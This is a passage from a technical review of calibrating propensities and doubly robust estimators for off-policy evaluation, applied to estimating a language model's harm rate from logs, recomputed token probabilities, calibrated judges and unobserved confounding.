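The better propensity model reduced the error of pure weighting by 39% and 56%, but it barely changed the doubly robust estimate. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the outcome model dominating the doubly robust estimate. That fits the vasopressor split, where the doubly robust error is almost the same as the outcome model's. It fits the random split less well, because the outcome model alone had an error of only 0.18 there. The weighted correction must therefore have added most of the doubly robust error of about 2, whichever propensity model supplied the weights. Each estimate used only 200 patients,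 and a correction based on so few sequences can be mostly noise.

### Gains where overlap is poor

Van der Laan and colleagues tested isotonic weights on eight settings of the ACIC-2017 benchmark, whose covariates come from an infant health programme. Each setting has 250 data sets of 4,302 records, and four of the settings have poor overlap. They estimated the propensities with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and put the resulting weights into a doubly robust estimator. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

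| Setting | Uncalibrated | Clipped at 1% and 99% | Platt scaling | Isotonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% (0.18) | 0% (0.24) | 68% (0.10) | 95% (0.07) |
| 20 | 56% (0.22) | 21% (0.26) | 87% (0.14) | 92% (0.18) |
| 22 | 18% (0.22) | 0% (0.28) | 32% (0.14) | 79% (0.12) |
| 24 | 53% (0.25) | 16% (0.30) | 84% (0.17) | 92% (0.22) |

Isotonic weights gave the best coverage of these four methods in every setting, but their coverage in setting 22 was only 79%. The bias that remained was 0.097, larger than the standard error of 0.076. With that much bias, even a 95% interval based on the correct standard error would contain the true effect only about 75% of the time. Coverage in setting 22 reached 95% when van der Laan and colleagues used the same weights in targeted maximum likelihood, a doubly robust method that uses the weights to adjust the outcome model's predictions.

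In settings 20 and 24, Platt scaling had lower overall error than isotonic weights but worse coverage. In setting 20, Platt scaling had a bias of 0.087 and a standard error of 0.11, while isotonic weights had a bias of 0.035 and a standard error of 0.17. An operator who wants a single best estimate in these settings would prefer Platt scaling, but isotonic weights are better for a reliable upper limit on the harm rate because their wider intervals usually contain the true rate.

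In the four settings with good overlap, calibration made almost no difference. With and without isotonic weights, the root mean squared error was the same to the two significant figures reported, and coverage differed by at most one percentage point. Coverage without calibration was already between 91% and 100%.

Ballinari and Bearth found a similar pattern in fully simulated data with a true effect of 0.5. They drew 1,000 samples for each set-up and compared six calibration methods. The table shows results for boosted trees with 2,000 records and an outcome that is hard to model. Each cell gives the root mean squared error and then the coverage.

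| True propensities | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn, good overlap | 0.050, 94% | 0.050, 95% | 0.049, 95% |
| Hard to learn, from 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.086, 76% | 0.057, 94% | 0.057, 94% |
| Hard to learn, from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.199, 8% | 0.070, 93% | 0.067, 93% |

Almost all of the improvement came from lower bias. In the last row, Platt scaling reduced the bias from 0.191 to 0.031, while the standard deviation rose slightly. In the middle row's set-up, the advantage of calibration shrank as the samples grew to 4,000 and 8,000 records, because the uncalibrated propensities also improved. The easy set-up has both good overlap and a simple logistic formula for the propensity, so these simulations can't separate the effect of overlap from that of an easy function to learn.

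### Which propensity models benefit

Klaassen and colleagues compared propensity models on four simulated data sets of 2,000 or 4,000 records. They fitted the propensities with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, and calibrated them with isotonic regression on the whole sample. The table gives root mean squared errors for the doubly robust estimate.

| Simulation | Logistic, uncalibrated | Logistic, isotonic | Boosted trees, uncalibrated | Boosted trees, clipped at 1% | Boosted trees, isotonic |
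|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Calibration greatly improved the boosted trees, which tended to be overconfident, and it beat clipping in all four simulations. But the calibrated trees did only about as well as logistic regression, which needed calibration in just one of the four.

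The random forests had even larger errors, from tens of millions into the billions without calibration or clipping, because some estimated propensities were practically zero. Isotonic calibration reduced these errors to between 0.06 and 0.11. Klaassen and colleagues left every model at its default settings, so calibration partly made up for poor tuning. Ballinari (2024), in *Calibrating Doubly-Robust Estimators with Unbalanced Treatment Assignment*, warns that a popular implementation of random forests lets a tree's final group contain a single record by default, which can make propensities highly unstable when few records received the treatment.

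Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni reached a similar conclusion about pure weighting in 2024. According to Klaassen and colleagues, the 2024 study found that Platt scaling considerably improved estimates based on tree models but did little for logistic regression. Deshpande and Kuleshov had reported large gains even for logistic regression. Klaassen and colleagues suggest that this was because one of Deshpande and Kuleshov's simulations assigned treatment deterministically, so a smooth logistic curve was bound to be miscalibrated. When they made the assignment random, the large gains disappeared.

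In simulation 3 of the same experiments, with boosted trees, adding an outcome model reduced the error more than calibration did. Weighting alone had an error of 2.07. Calibration reduced it to 0.43, adding an outcome model without calibration reduced it to 0.14, and doing both reduced it to 0.07.

### When calibration makes the estimate worse

In Ballinari and Bearth's easiest set-up, calibrating the propensities with isotonic regression raised the error for boosted trees from 0.049 to 1.281, which is more than twice the true effect. Some calibrated propensities had reached zero or one, so Ballinari and Bearth advise against isotonic regression.

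Klaassen and colleagues disagree and attribute the failure to calibrating on too few records. They tried several ways of dividing the data. Isotonic regression was stable without meaningful clipping when they calibrated on the whole sample, as van der Laan and colleagues recommend. When they instead set aside part of each training sample for calibration, the error for logistic regression rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in simulation 2 and from 0.07 to 0.13 in simulation 3. This left fewer records for fitting both the propensity model and the calibration, and the estimated propensities had not needed calibration in these cases.

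Platt scaling can also increase the error. In Ballinari and Bearth's most difficult set-up, it raised the error from 0.159 to 0.285 when used with lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, while Venn–Abers calibration reduced it to 0.075. These figures, from their own table, contradict their statement that every method except isotonic regression at least halved the error in that set-up. An analyst who looked only at coverage would have counted Platt scaling as a success, since coverage rose from 29% to 84%, but it rose only because the estimates became about three times as variable and the intervals widened accordingly.

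Ballinari and Bearth advise choosing the method with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the choice actually made (1 or 0). Analysts can compute it from the log, and in the simulations a lower score generally went with less bias. The score is much less informative when one choice is rare.

### When one choice is rare

An operator who has just introduced model B may have very few of its answers. Ballinari and Bearth's real-data example has the same imbalance. Of 80,706 unemployed people in Switzerland, 2,412 took a language course, and the outcome was the number of months they worked in the next half-year. In the full data, the doubly robust estimate was a 0.59-month reduction in employment from taking the course, probably because participants had less time to look for work. In a random eighth of the data, the uncalibrated estimate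 was a reduction of 0.73 months. Platt scaling, which had the lowest Brier score, reduced this to 0.61 months.

This is weak evidence for calibration. The true effect is unknown, and calibration raised the standard error from 0.063 to 0.089, so in one sample the move towards 0.59 could easily be due to chance. Ballinari and Bearth say that ten further random draws confirm the pattern. Calibration lowered the Brier score from 0.02878 to 0.02839. Assigning everyone the overall participation rate of 3% would have scored about 0.0290, so neither set of propensities predicted participation much better than a constant. An operator choosing between calibration methods for a rarely used model would have to rely on differences this small.

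Ballinari proposes a different approach for rare treatments. Suppose B answered 100 of 4,000 prompts. The analyst keeps all 100, draws about 100 of the other 3,900 at random, and fits the propensity model to this balanced sample. Its probabilities are then far too high for the full log, so the analyst converts each fitted value q into

p = γq / (γq + 1 − q),

where γ is the ratio of B's answers to A's, here 100/3,900. A fitted value of 0.5 becomes 0.025. This conversion only undoes the sampling. If the model was overconfident within the balanced sample, it remains so.

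In simulations with 4,000 records, 2.5% of them treated, this reduced the root mean squared error from 0.188 to 0.129. Clipping propensities at 1% achieved almost three-quarters of that reduction. With 10% treated, there was no gain over the ordinary estimator, whose error was 0.060 compared with 0.062. In another simulation, built on real covariates of unemployed people, the error fell from 0.172 to 0.143 with 4,000 records and 5% treated.

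The improvement came from lower variance, whereas Ballinari and Bearth's simulations had mostly shown lower bias. With 2.5% treated, the standard deviation fell from 0.188 to 0.123, but the bias rose from 0.008 to 0.038. The ordinary intervals were too wide and covered the truth 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the new method.

### Recommendations and long sequences

Recommendation logs have missing outcomes because people mostly rate items they expected to like. Kweon and Yu (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, calibrate both the propensities and the model that predicts the recommender's errors on unrated items. The adjustment can differ between users because the models' scores are distributed differently for different users. They report better recommendations on real data sets than earlier doubly robust methods produced. This is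 only indirect evidence about harm rates, because a recommender can rank items better even if its estimate of an average remains biased.

In long sequences, multiplying propensities across many steps soon produces unusable weights. The alternative is to weight each recorded situation and choice by how often the target policy would reach it, relative to how often it appears in the log. This ratio is unobserved, but the correct one must satisfy a balance condition, in which the weight of a situation matches the number of sequences that start there plus the number that arrive there from weighted earlier steps, with later steps counting for less.

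van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply isotonic calibration to these ratios. They repeatedly fit a non-decreasing function of the original ratios until the condition holds on average among records with the same calibrated ratio. They tested this with four existing ways of estimating the ratios, on simulated walking robots from the D4RL benchmark and on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

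| Benchmark | Paired comparisons | Value error, uncalibrated | Value error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | 960 | 2.99 | 0.710 |
| CartPole | 160 | 0.176 | 0.110 |

Calibration reduced the average error in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot data and target policy. The gain depended on the effective sample size of the original weights. The error fell by 81% where that size was at least half the number of records, but rose by 17% where it was lowest. Poor overlap therefore limits calibration here, even though calibration helped most when overlap was poor in the single-decision experiments. The two findings are compatible because poor overlap leaves more error to correct but fewer relevant records for estimating the correction.

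The averages also do not show that calibration made one of the four methods, a neural version of fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, less accurate. Calibration reduced this method's violation of the balance condition but raised its average value error from 0.465 to 1.03. Without calibration, its error was already below the calibrated D4RL average of 0.710, so choosing a better estimator could matter more than calibrating.

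### From common outcomes to rare harms

Calibration helped most when a flexible model produced propensities that were too extreme, overlap was poor, and the log still had enough records of the rarer choice to correct them. It added little to logistic regression or where overlap was good, and it made estimates worse when it had too few records to learn from or used a curve that fitted the scores badly. The outcomes in these experiments were mostly quantities measured in every record, such as months of work or simulated scores with normal noise. Rare harms differ because most records contain almost no information about them.

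The running example shows the size of the difference when the overconfident classifier gives propensities of 0.02 and 0.60 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, and the outcome model predicts 1% harm on sensitive prompts instead of 2%. The table assumes that calibration recovers the true propensities exactly.

| Records | Root mean squared error, uncalibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated error as a share of the true rate |
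|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0023 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 16% |

With 4,000 records, about the size of most of these data sets, calibration would reduce the error to a fifth, but the estimate would still be of little use. Logs of that size would contain on average only 0.8 harmful answers from B to sensitive prompts, and about 45% of them would contain none. Intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable with so few events, so the coverage gains in these experiments may not hold for rare harms.

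Rare harms don't make calibration harder, because it uses only the logged choices. In a log of 4,000 prompts, 400 of them sensitive, B would answer about 40 of the sensitive ones, and the observed share would typically be within about 15% of the true propensity. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how well an operator can repair the propensities than to how accurate the resulting harm rate will be.

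These experiments are also a better guide to routers than to generated text. Apart from the robot tasks, the medical and simulated experiments involved between two and 25 possible choices, and a router choosing among a few models is similar. An analyst can count how often the router picked a particular model at a given score and compare that frequency with the logged probability. A long reply may appear only once in the log, so the analyst can't check its probability in the same way.

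## Experiments with language-model outputs

An operator who logged only the text of replies has to recompute each reply's propensity, and slight errors in the token probabilities can make the weights badly wrong.

### Recomputing the probability of a reply

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so the propensity of a reply with T tokens is

e(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) × p(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × p(a_T | x, a₁, …, a_(T−1)).

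If each of 500 tokens had a probability of 0.7, the propensity would be about 10⁻⁷⁷. Software avoids such tiny numbers by adding the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The logarithm of the importance weight is then the sum, over all tokens, of the target model's log probability minus the logging model's.

An operator who didn't save the logging model's probabilities can recompute them by teacher forcing, which means running the model on the prompt and the logged reply and looking up the probability of each logged token given the prompt and the logged tokens before it. Because the whole reply is already known, one pass gives the probabilities for every position. The target model's probabilities are always computed this way, since it didn't generate the logged replies.

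A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios of target to logging probability, so small errors in the ratios can compound. If each ratio is 1% too large, the weight of a 500-token reply is too large by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If the 1% errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the weight is typically off by about 1% × √500, or 22%.

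Self-normalising the weights doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction, because replies differ in length. An error that inflates the weight by 1% per token would multiply the weight of a 100-token reply by 2.7, but a 500-token reply would count for about 54 times as much as it should relative to the shorter one. Any harm that is more common in long replies would dominate the estimate.

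### How far recomputed probabilities drift

Most measurements of these errors come from research on reinforcement learning, where one program generates replies and another computes the training updates. Both programs load the same model, so they should compute the same probabilities.

Rounding is one reason a model's output probabilities can differ between runs. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the software, the number of processors and the other requests on the server. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same prompts with fixed random seeds under 12 combinations of batch size and number of processors. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs per prompt. Across four models, the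 largest gap in the probabilities of the leading tokens averaged between 0.007 and 0.031 per position. Forcing every set-up to add in the same order removed the gap but made generation 22% to 63% slower.

The errors are concentrated in tokens about which the model was unsure. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that random variation between runs matters most for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that helps explain this. If q is the probability used in sampling, p the recomputed one and ε the difference between their log-odds, then

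p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε).

With ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.05 when p is 0.5 but only 1.001 when p is 0.99.

Yu and colleagues compared two common programs on about 12 million tokens from each of two models in the same family, an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it uses. The two programs used different sub-networks in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. The standard deviation of ε was 0.29 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.10 for the ordinary one.

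In the mixture-of-experts model, the typical gap was about 12% for tokens with a probability below 0.5, 4% for those between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.001% for those above 0.999. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the propensity of a 500-token reply with the same mix of tokens would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. Occasional large errors would make this worse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found small average gaps in an ordinary model, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1.0 in log probability, which changes the weight by a factor of 2.7 through a single token.

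Number formats also affect the training-inference mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared two 16-bit formats. With BF16, the standard one, the mismatch for whole replies grew with their length. FP16, which can represent differences eight times finer, made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

Many operators also serve compressed models to save memory. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, generated replies with an 8-bit version of a small model and recomputed the probabilities at 16 bits. The log probabilities differed by about 0.02 per token, and the differences added up to 8.9 over long replies, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. When generation and recomputation both used 16 bits, the difference was below 0.001 per token, which would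 add up to a factor of less than 1.65 over 500 tokens.

On average, such errors make the recomputed log propensities too low, which makes the weights too large. When rounding during sampling raises a token's probability, the model draws that token more often, so the logged tokens tend to have had higher probabilities in sampling than in the recomputation.

Truncated sampling has the same effect. Many systems use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the retained tokens held 98% of the probability on average, recomputing the propensity of a 500-token reply without this rescaling would understate it by a factor of about 24,000. Overlap also fails for any reply the target model might give that contains a discarded token, because the logging system could not have produced it. Qi and colleagues switched top-p sampling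 off to make the probabilities comparable.

The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so an operator who saved only the text may recompute the probability of a different token sequence from the one the model produced. Li and colleagues recommend passing on the original token identifiers and reporting probabilities under the distribution from which the tokens were sampled.

Saving the logging probabilities when the model writes the reply removes most of the bias caused by errors in them. Errors in the target model's recomputed probabilities matter less. If the logging probabilities are exact, the estimate is of the target model's harm rate as the scoring software runs it, which should be almost the same as the served model's.

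When another company serves the model through an API, repeating a request later may not return the original probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that GPT-4.1's log probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of identical requests, each consisting of the letter "x".

### A model that did not match its own clone

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan tested how well estimates based on recomputed probabilities work. They began with 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and kept the 4,961 for which they could score every reply. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were a clone that differed only in its random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the original model with a different system prompt, and a version set up to give poor, confusing answers.

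Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators, using GPT-5's quality scores for every reply as the outcomes, not harms. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every reply and acted as the judge. They used between 500 and 5,000 prompts and gave the estimators GPT-5's scores for between 5% and 100% of them. They repeated each combination 50 times, for 16,250 runs in total.

The clone can be used to check the propensities because it is the same model as the logging policy. Every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the records, but it was 26%. If the errors in the log weights were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 1.16, so a typical weight was wrong by a factor of about three. Both probabilities in each ratio came from teacher forcing, so any error that affected them equally cancelled. The recomputed propensities may therefore have been further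 off than the weights.

For the other policies, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the full sample size. By that measure, 100,000 labelled records would be equivalent to about 600 fresh replies from the policy with the changed system prompt. An operator who can run the target model could label 600 fresh replies instead, and would need no propensities.

### Stable weights that carried little information

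Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights. They used isotonic regression to replace the raw weights with two sets that depend only on the judge's score, one rising with the score and one falling. They blended these sets with a constant weight of 1, choosing the blend that minimised the variance of the estimate, and rescaled the result to average 1.

If the score captures everything about a reply that matters for the outcome, the operator needs only one weight per score. For example, if a certain score would go to 2% of the target's replies and 1% of the logged replies, each logged reply with that score should have a weight of 2. This differs from propensity calibration because no step compares a probability with how often the logging model made a choice.

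The table gives the effective sample size before and after stabilisation, along with two diagnostics for the coverage bound discussed below.

| Target policy | Raw weights | Stabilised weights | Share of log typical of target | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
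| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

The next table compares the main estimators. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. The error and coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy, but the ranking figures include it.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Policy pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, raw | 0.160 | 98.3% | 38.3% |
| Weighting, stabilised | 0.025 | 99.1% | 47.1% |
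| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 99.2% | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 0.022 | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised, judge adjusted for length | 0.026 | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| Fresh replies, raw judge | 0.083 | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Fresh replies, calibrated judge | 0.022 | 85.0% | 91.8% |
| Fresh replies, judge adjusted for length | 0.026 | 86.1% | 94.4% |

Stabilisation cut the error of pure weighting by 84%, but stabilised weighting still ranked pairs of policies slightly less accurately than chance. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, which was designed to be bad. Ranking those four correctly and the other six at random would give 70% accuracy on average, so stabilised weighting couldn't reliably identify even that policy as the worse one.

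The effective sample sizes may explain this. An effective sample size of 95% or 99% means that the weights are nearly equal, and with equal weights the estimate is the logging model's own average, whichever policy is being evaluated. The constant weight in the blend pushes the weights toward equality because it has no variance. The error was still small, probably because the policies in the error figure were all similar in quality to the logging model. An operator who used such weights to estimate a harm rate could get roughly the current model's rate for any candidate, with diagnostics that look healthy and an interval wide enough to seem cautious.

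Stabilisation raised the doubly robust estimator's share of correctly ranked pairs from 78.3% to 90.9%. But scoring fresh replies with the calibrated judge, without any weights, reached 91.8%. Adjusting the judge for reply length raised both methods to about 94%.

The doubly robust estimator also needed fresh replies. Its first term averages the outcome model's predictions over every reply the target might write. Those replies can't all be listed, so Landesberg and Narayan sampled some from the target. The logs contributed only the weighted correction, which mostly added noise.

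### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan argue that accurate propensities would not have been enough. Take a set of replies that are typical of the target, with probability α under the target and β under the logging model. Their bound states that the standard error of a weighted estimate from n records is at least

σ · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²) / √n.

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any reply in the set, and χ² measures how much the two models' reply distributions differ within the set. In the benchmark, the set contained the 90% of target replies with the highest average log-probability per token under the target model, so α was 0.9. The fourth column of the earlier table estimates β, and the last column gives the factor by which the bound inflates the standard error.

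If σ were 0.2, a plain average of 4,961 fresh outcomes would have a standard error of about 0.003. Multiplying that by 24 to 61 would give a standard error between 0.07 and 0.17, too large to separate policies of similar quality. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logs only if at least 70% of the logged replies are typical of the target, and only the clone met that threshold.

The numbers don't fit Landesberg and Narayan's emphasis on β very well. For the three policies that failed, α/√β is only between 1.3 and 2.1. If the inflation factors follow the formula, most of the inflation must come from the mismatch within the set. That mismatch term is sensitive to errors in the token probabilities, and the clone's results show signs of such errors. Its share was 79.6% instead of 90%, and its inflation factor was 1.9 instead of about 1. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't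 cleanly separate the effects of wrong propensities from those of poor coverage.

The bound is also less useful for rare harms. It uses the smallest outcome variation anywhere in the set, which is close to zero if some typical replies are almost certainly harmless. The bound then allows a very small standard error, even though overlap is just as poor.

### Fresh replies and a calibrated judge

Labelling fresh replies can be expensive. In the benchmark, GPT-5's scores cost about 16 times as much as the judge's, so the recommended method scores every reply with the judge and only a random sample with GPT-5.

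Judge calibration starts by fitting an isotonic regression f from the judge's scores S to the trusted labels y. The estimate is then

(1/n) Σᵢ f(Sᵢ) + (1/|L|) Σ_(i in L) [yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Sᵢ)],

where L is the labelled sample and f₋ᵢ is a version of f fitted without record i or others from the same prompt. This is a doubly robust estimator in which the propensity is the probability of labelling a reply. The operator sets that probability, so it is known exactly, and each reply needs only one number instead of a product of hundreds.

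With the raw judge, none of the 50 repetitions gave an interval containing the true value. Calibrating the judge but treating the fitted curve as exact gave coverage of only 15% to 52%. When Landesberg and Narayan refitted the curve in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples and used the formula above, coverage rose to between 93% and 99%. With 5,000 prompts, 5% of them labelled, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

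A curve fitted on one model's replies may be wrong for another's. Landesberg and Narayan test this by labelling a small sample from each target and checking whether the average of y − f(S) is zero. The clone, the larger model and the changed system prompt passed. The unhelpful policy, which an operator would most want to catch, failed because the calibrated judge overrated its replies by 0.31 on average.

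They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy for this test, which is far too few for rare harms. At the running example's harm rate of 0.0029, a random sample of 200 replies would contain 0.58 harmful ones on average, and 56% of samples that size would contain none. An operator would need about 3,400 labels to expect ten harmful replies.

Some operators already generate fresh replies to live prompts, but correcting the harm labels brings further problems.

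### Matching replies by meaning

OTROPE, which Xiang and colleagues propose for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, also starts from fresh replies from the target model. Only an older model's replies have human labels, but automatic judges score both sets. The estimate is the judges' average score on the N target replies plus a weighted average of their errors on the n labelled replies. A doubly robust estimator has the same form but uses different weights.

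An embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE chooses weights that bring the labelled replies as close as possible to the target replies in this space. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Because the weights are free to vary, the exact solution gives each target reply's share of the weight to the nearest labelled reply. A labelled reply that is nearest to three of 1,000 target replies gets a weight of 0.003. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several neighbours.

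OTROPE was tested on human preferences between chatbot answers. The task was to estimate the share of comparisons that the target wins, using the combined scores of several small models that acted as judges. The table gives mean absolute errors over ten runs.

| Target | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
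| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, but in the second row its results varied so much between runs that the advantage could be due to chance. In the first row's setting, the judges alone had an error of 0.256 and the weighted labels alone had an error of 0.258, so the gain came from combining them.

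Xiang and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of replies. The doubly robust column therefore doesn't show how well token probabilities would have done. The classifier's features also mattered a lot. When word counts replaced the embeddings, the doubly robust error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023 and OTROPE's fell from 0.049 to 0.013. With word counts and majority voting among the judges, the doubly robust estimator was slightly better for GPT-4, with an error of 0.105 against OTROPE's 0.114.

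OTROPE converges to the correct value if the judges become accurate everywhere, whatever the weights. Otherwise it needs two main assumptions. The first is overlap in the embedding space, meaning that every kind of target reply has labelled replies nearby. This is weaker than overlap in exact text, because a refusal can be matched with another that is worded differently. The second is that the judges' errors change smoothly across the space. This is doubtful for harms, since two medical answers that differ only in one digit of a dose may have almost identical embeddings even though only one is dangerous.

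The method also assumes that both models received the same mix of prompts. This assumption doesn't hold for the router that Frauen and colleagues describe, which sends harder queries to a larger model.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. One part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is roughly the number of dimensions that the labelled replies occupy. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Above two dimensions, the guarantee is too weak to support ordinary confidence intervals, which require the bias to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Even the smallest error in the table, 0.010, is more than three times the harm rate in the running example.

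### What an operator can calibrate instead

Propensity calibration compares a predicted probability with a frequency, so it needs cases where a choice was made and cases where it wasn't. A router's log has both, because every prompt went to either A or B, but a log of replies contains only what the model wrote. The operator could rerun the logging model on the same prompt and count how often it gave the same reply, but a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷ would never reappear.

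Individual tokens recur, so their probabilities can be checked if the serving software also saved the probabilities of the alternatives. Among candidate tokens with a recomputed probability of 0.9, the model should have chosen about 90%. But this check is too weak, because an output's propensity is the product of its token probabilities and small errors can compound. Even with a million such tokens, the observed share would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, and an error of that size in the same direction on 500 tokens would change the propensity by about 17%.

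Even perfectly calibrated token probabilities would leave large errors in the recomputed propensities. Suppose that half of the tokens scored at 0.9 really had a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.85. The score is calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.9. But for a reply with 300 tokens of the first kind and 200 of the second, the recomputed propensity would be too low by a factor of about 120.

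If a router chose between models at random, the operator can treat the model as the action and the reply as part of the outcome. The operator then needs only the router's probability of choosing each model, not the probability of the text, and can calibrate it as before. This works only for models that already appear in the log.

For a new model, the operator can weight each logged reply by a classifier's odds that the new model wrote it, as Sondhi and colleagues do, and calibrate the classifier. The operator knows which model wrote each reply, so they can check the classifier's probabilities by counting. If the logged replies and the new model's replies are equal in number, the new model should have written a fifth of the replies scored at 0.2, and each logged reply with that score gets a weight of 0.25.

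Replies that the classifier can't distinguish still share a weight. If the target model gives a wrong dose ten times as often as the logging model but otherwise writes the same way, logged replies with that mistake should have a weight of ten. A classifier whose output doesn't depend on the dose would give them a weight of about one, and it could still be perfectly calibrated.

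## Logs in which users choose the model for unrecorded reasons

A classifier that ignores the dose in a medical answer could be improved, because the dose is in the logged text. But no model fitted to the log can use a factor that was never recorded.

Suppose that users in the running example choose between A and B themselves. Half of the sensitive prompts come from users in acute distress, but the log doesn't record the distress. Distressed users choose B less often than other users, and B harms them more often.

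| Sensitive prompts | Distressed users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Answered by B | 3,000 (6%) | 7,000 (14%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Harms among B's answers | 144 (4.8%) | 56 (0.8%) | 200 (2%) |
| Harms if B answered every prompt | 2,400 | 400 | 2,800 |

The log contains only the totals in the first three rows, which match the original example. A propensity of 0.1 is calibrated on sensitive prompts. If distress is unrelated to everything else in the log, the propensity is also calibrated within every subgroup defined by logged variables. An outcome model that predicts 2% harm on sensitive prompts matches B's held-out records exactly. Every estimator described so far would therefore converge to 0.0029 at best, but the true harm rate of "always B" is now 0.0037, because B would cause 2,800 harms on sensitive prompts and 900 on ordinary ones.

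No check on the log can reveal the error. Calibration checks compare propensities with logged choices, and both are the same whether or not distress matters. The test that Robins and colleagues sketched, which pairs the propensities with different outcome models, also misses the error, because the estimate is 0.0029 whether the outcome model predicts 0%, 1% or 2% harm on sensitive prompts. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, explain that hidden confounding can't be ruled out from data because some of the relevant outcomes are never observed. Here, the unobserved outcomes are the harms B would have caused on the prompts that A answered.

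In a well-known example from medicine, Willett reviewed the observational studies of beta carotene in 1990 and concluded that they strongly supported a protective effect against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. Zhao and colleagues think the most probable reason for the disagreement is that the observational studies hadn't controlled adequately for confounding, since people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

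This problem can remain even when users don't choose the model. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that automated policies in technology firms also depend on features that nobody logs. The text of a prompt may reveal some of the user's distress, so an operator should at least give it to both models. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to adjust for how a router assigned queries.

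### A small experiment plus replay

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log in which users chose the model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored contexts.

Their causal graph has five variables: the recorded context X, the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, the output M and the outcome Y. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the outcome, but it does not affect the output once the context and the model are fixed. The model affects the outcome only through the output.

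Their theorem states that, under these conditions, the expected outcome of model a in context x is

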